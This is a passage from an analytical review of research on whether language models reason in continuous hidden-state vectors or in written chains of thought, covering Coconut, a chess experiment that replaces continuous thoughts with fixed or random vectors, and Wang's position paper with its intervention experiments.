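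If a model trained this way solves more problems than one that reasons in words, the vectors may carry useful information that the tokens would have lost. But the extra positions also give the model more computation before it answers, whatever they contain, and this could also explain the improvement. For this reason, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) treats Coconut as only medium-strength evidence. It also cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks.

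Training a model to use its top-layer vectors also rewards it for storing useful information there, so an ordinary model's vectors may never have held that information. The new weights may also make the model better at the task even if it doesn't use the vectors. The comparison therefore needs two other models, one trained on the same data with the same number of positions but uninformative vectors, and one given the same amount of training on written reasoning.

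A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because the bottom layer of an ordinary model has only received token embeddings and may be unable to use a top-layer vector, even one full of relevant information. One could keep the model fixed and train only a small map that translates top-layer vectors into inputs. A gain would then depend on information the ordinary model had computed, although a powerful map could learn part of the task itself, as a powerful probe can.

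### Silent reasoning in a chess model

*The Weight of Silence* tests whether a trained model needs the content of its continuous thoughts. The model is Qwen3-14B with a small set of additional trained weights. It first learned from 12,002 chess positions to write an analysis in five sections and then a move. Further training replaced each of the first two sections with two continuous thoughts. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded good legal moves and penalized illegal moves and false claims of checkmate.

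On 100 test positions, the share of legal moves rose from 48% before reinforcement learning to 61% after it, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 to zero. The model did not find the best move any more often (10% before, 9% after). A version that wrote out all its reasoning reached 52% legal moves after reinforcement learning. The 9-point gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, assuming the scores are independent, and each version was trained only once, so there is little evidence that silent reasoning was better.

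The main experiment interfered with the four thoughts in five ways and measured the share of legal moves.

| Content of the four thought positions | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 |
| One fixed vector, averaged over 30 other boards | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of similar length | 48 | 60 |
| Positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
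| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

(The paper attributes the difference between 58% and the earlier 61% to small numerical variations between runs.)

The second and third rows provide the strongest argument against a scratchpad. A fixed vector contains no information about the current board, and a random vector also lacks what all boards have in common. If the model were using an analysis stored at these positions, either replacement should have made it play fewer legal moves. Neither did, before or after reinforcement learning. In a larger test of the final model on 1,000 board positions, the replacements again made no detectable difference, while removing the thoughts caused a small but significant drop in performance.

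The vectors also varied little across different boards, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.99. A lens that recovered the next chess piece about 94% of the time from ordinary written analysis found almost nothing coherent in the vectors. The paper concludes that the improvement comes from the trained weights and does not depend on what the vectors contain.

A similarity of 0.99 leaves some room for information about the board. If all the vectors share a large common part, each can still differ from it by about a tenth of the vector's length, and a low-variance direction can carry a strong signal. The replacement test is better evidence because it removed any such signal without affecting legality.

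The paper also reports that reinforcement learning made the model more robust, but this is less certain. With zeros in the thought positions, the model kept 2% of its legal moves before reinforcement learning and 16% after. However, the number of positions lost rose slightly, from 47 to 49. The paper gives both calculations and presents the first as the better measure because the two models start from different levels.

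The result is also too narrow to be a general case against continuous reasoning. The model still wrote three sections of analysis after the thoughts and could look back at the board throughout, so it may never have needed the vectors. When training replaced a third section, the share of legal moves fell to 19% and the researcher stopped, so the experiment did not reach the stage where vectors would have replaced all the analysis. The reward also never acted on the thoughts directly. In a variant that gave them a training signal, the share of legal moves reached only 50%, but according to the paper, this method uses a biased estimate of the gradient.

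A study of mathematics problems called Switch found that the model depended more on the vectors. *The Weight of Silence* reports that replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, and skipping them lowered it by 19. The tests used only problems that the model had already solved with its silent steps, so, as in the patching control, any disturbance could only lower the score. Part of the 9.5-point drop may therefore reflect instability in the model's answers.

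### The case for reasoning in hidden states

Wang argues in the position paper that language models reason mainly in their hidden states, and that their written reasoning is only a partial report. Wang compares this view with the views that models reason through the text they write and that the amount of computation is what matters.

The best evidence for the role of the text comes from systems in which the answer has to depend on it, such as when a separate program executes the written steps. The best evidence for the role of computation is the filler-token result. Wang supports the role of hidden states with three findings: hidden states can reveal the answer before the text does, written reasoning often misrepresents how the model reached its answer, and changing a few internal features can improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Neither the text nor the amount of computation alone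 easily explains all three.

Wang notes that many experiments change the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at the same time. Wang therefore calls for separate targeted changes to the text and to the hidden states, each with a control that uses the same computation but lacks the relevant content. Another condition adds only computation.

In Wang's own experiments with three models, the best approach depended on the task. Interventions on hidden states led by 1.9 points on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K. Written reasoning led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and extra computation led by 3.4 points on 500 competition mathematics problems. No approach clearly led on programming. These leads are small, and the HotpotQA setup favored written reasoning by making the answer depend on a written retrieval plan.

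A second set of tests addresses more directly whether the model uses its hidden states. Wang identified a part of the states that predicted the answer early. On GSM8K-Platinum, removing this part lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a comparable sham intervention, and copying it from correct runs into incorrect ones raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than a random patch. Accuracy was also 4.9 points higher when this part was kept and the text corrupted than when the text was kept and this part corrupted. On HotpotQA, keeping the text instead gave accuracy 1.9 points higher.

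That last comparison depends on how much damage each intervention does, and there is no common scale for damage to a sentence and damage to a vector. It also does not measure what the text leaves out, because a model may recover from corrupted text by returning to the problem in its prompt, even if the original text contained everything a reader would need.

The chess experiment meets one of Wang's main requirements, because the fixed vector keeps the number of positions the same and removes only their content. By that standard, its result counts against reasoning in the four continuous thoughts. But Wang's claim covers all hidden states that carry intermediate results, including those at the tokens of the board description and the three written sections. The experiment did not directly replace any of these, so the model may still have worked out its moves there.
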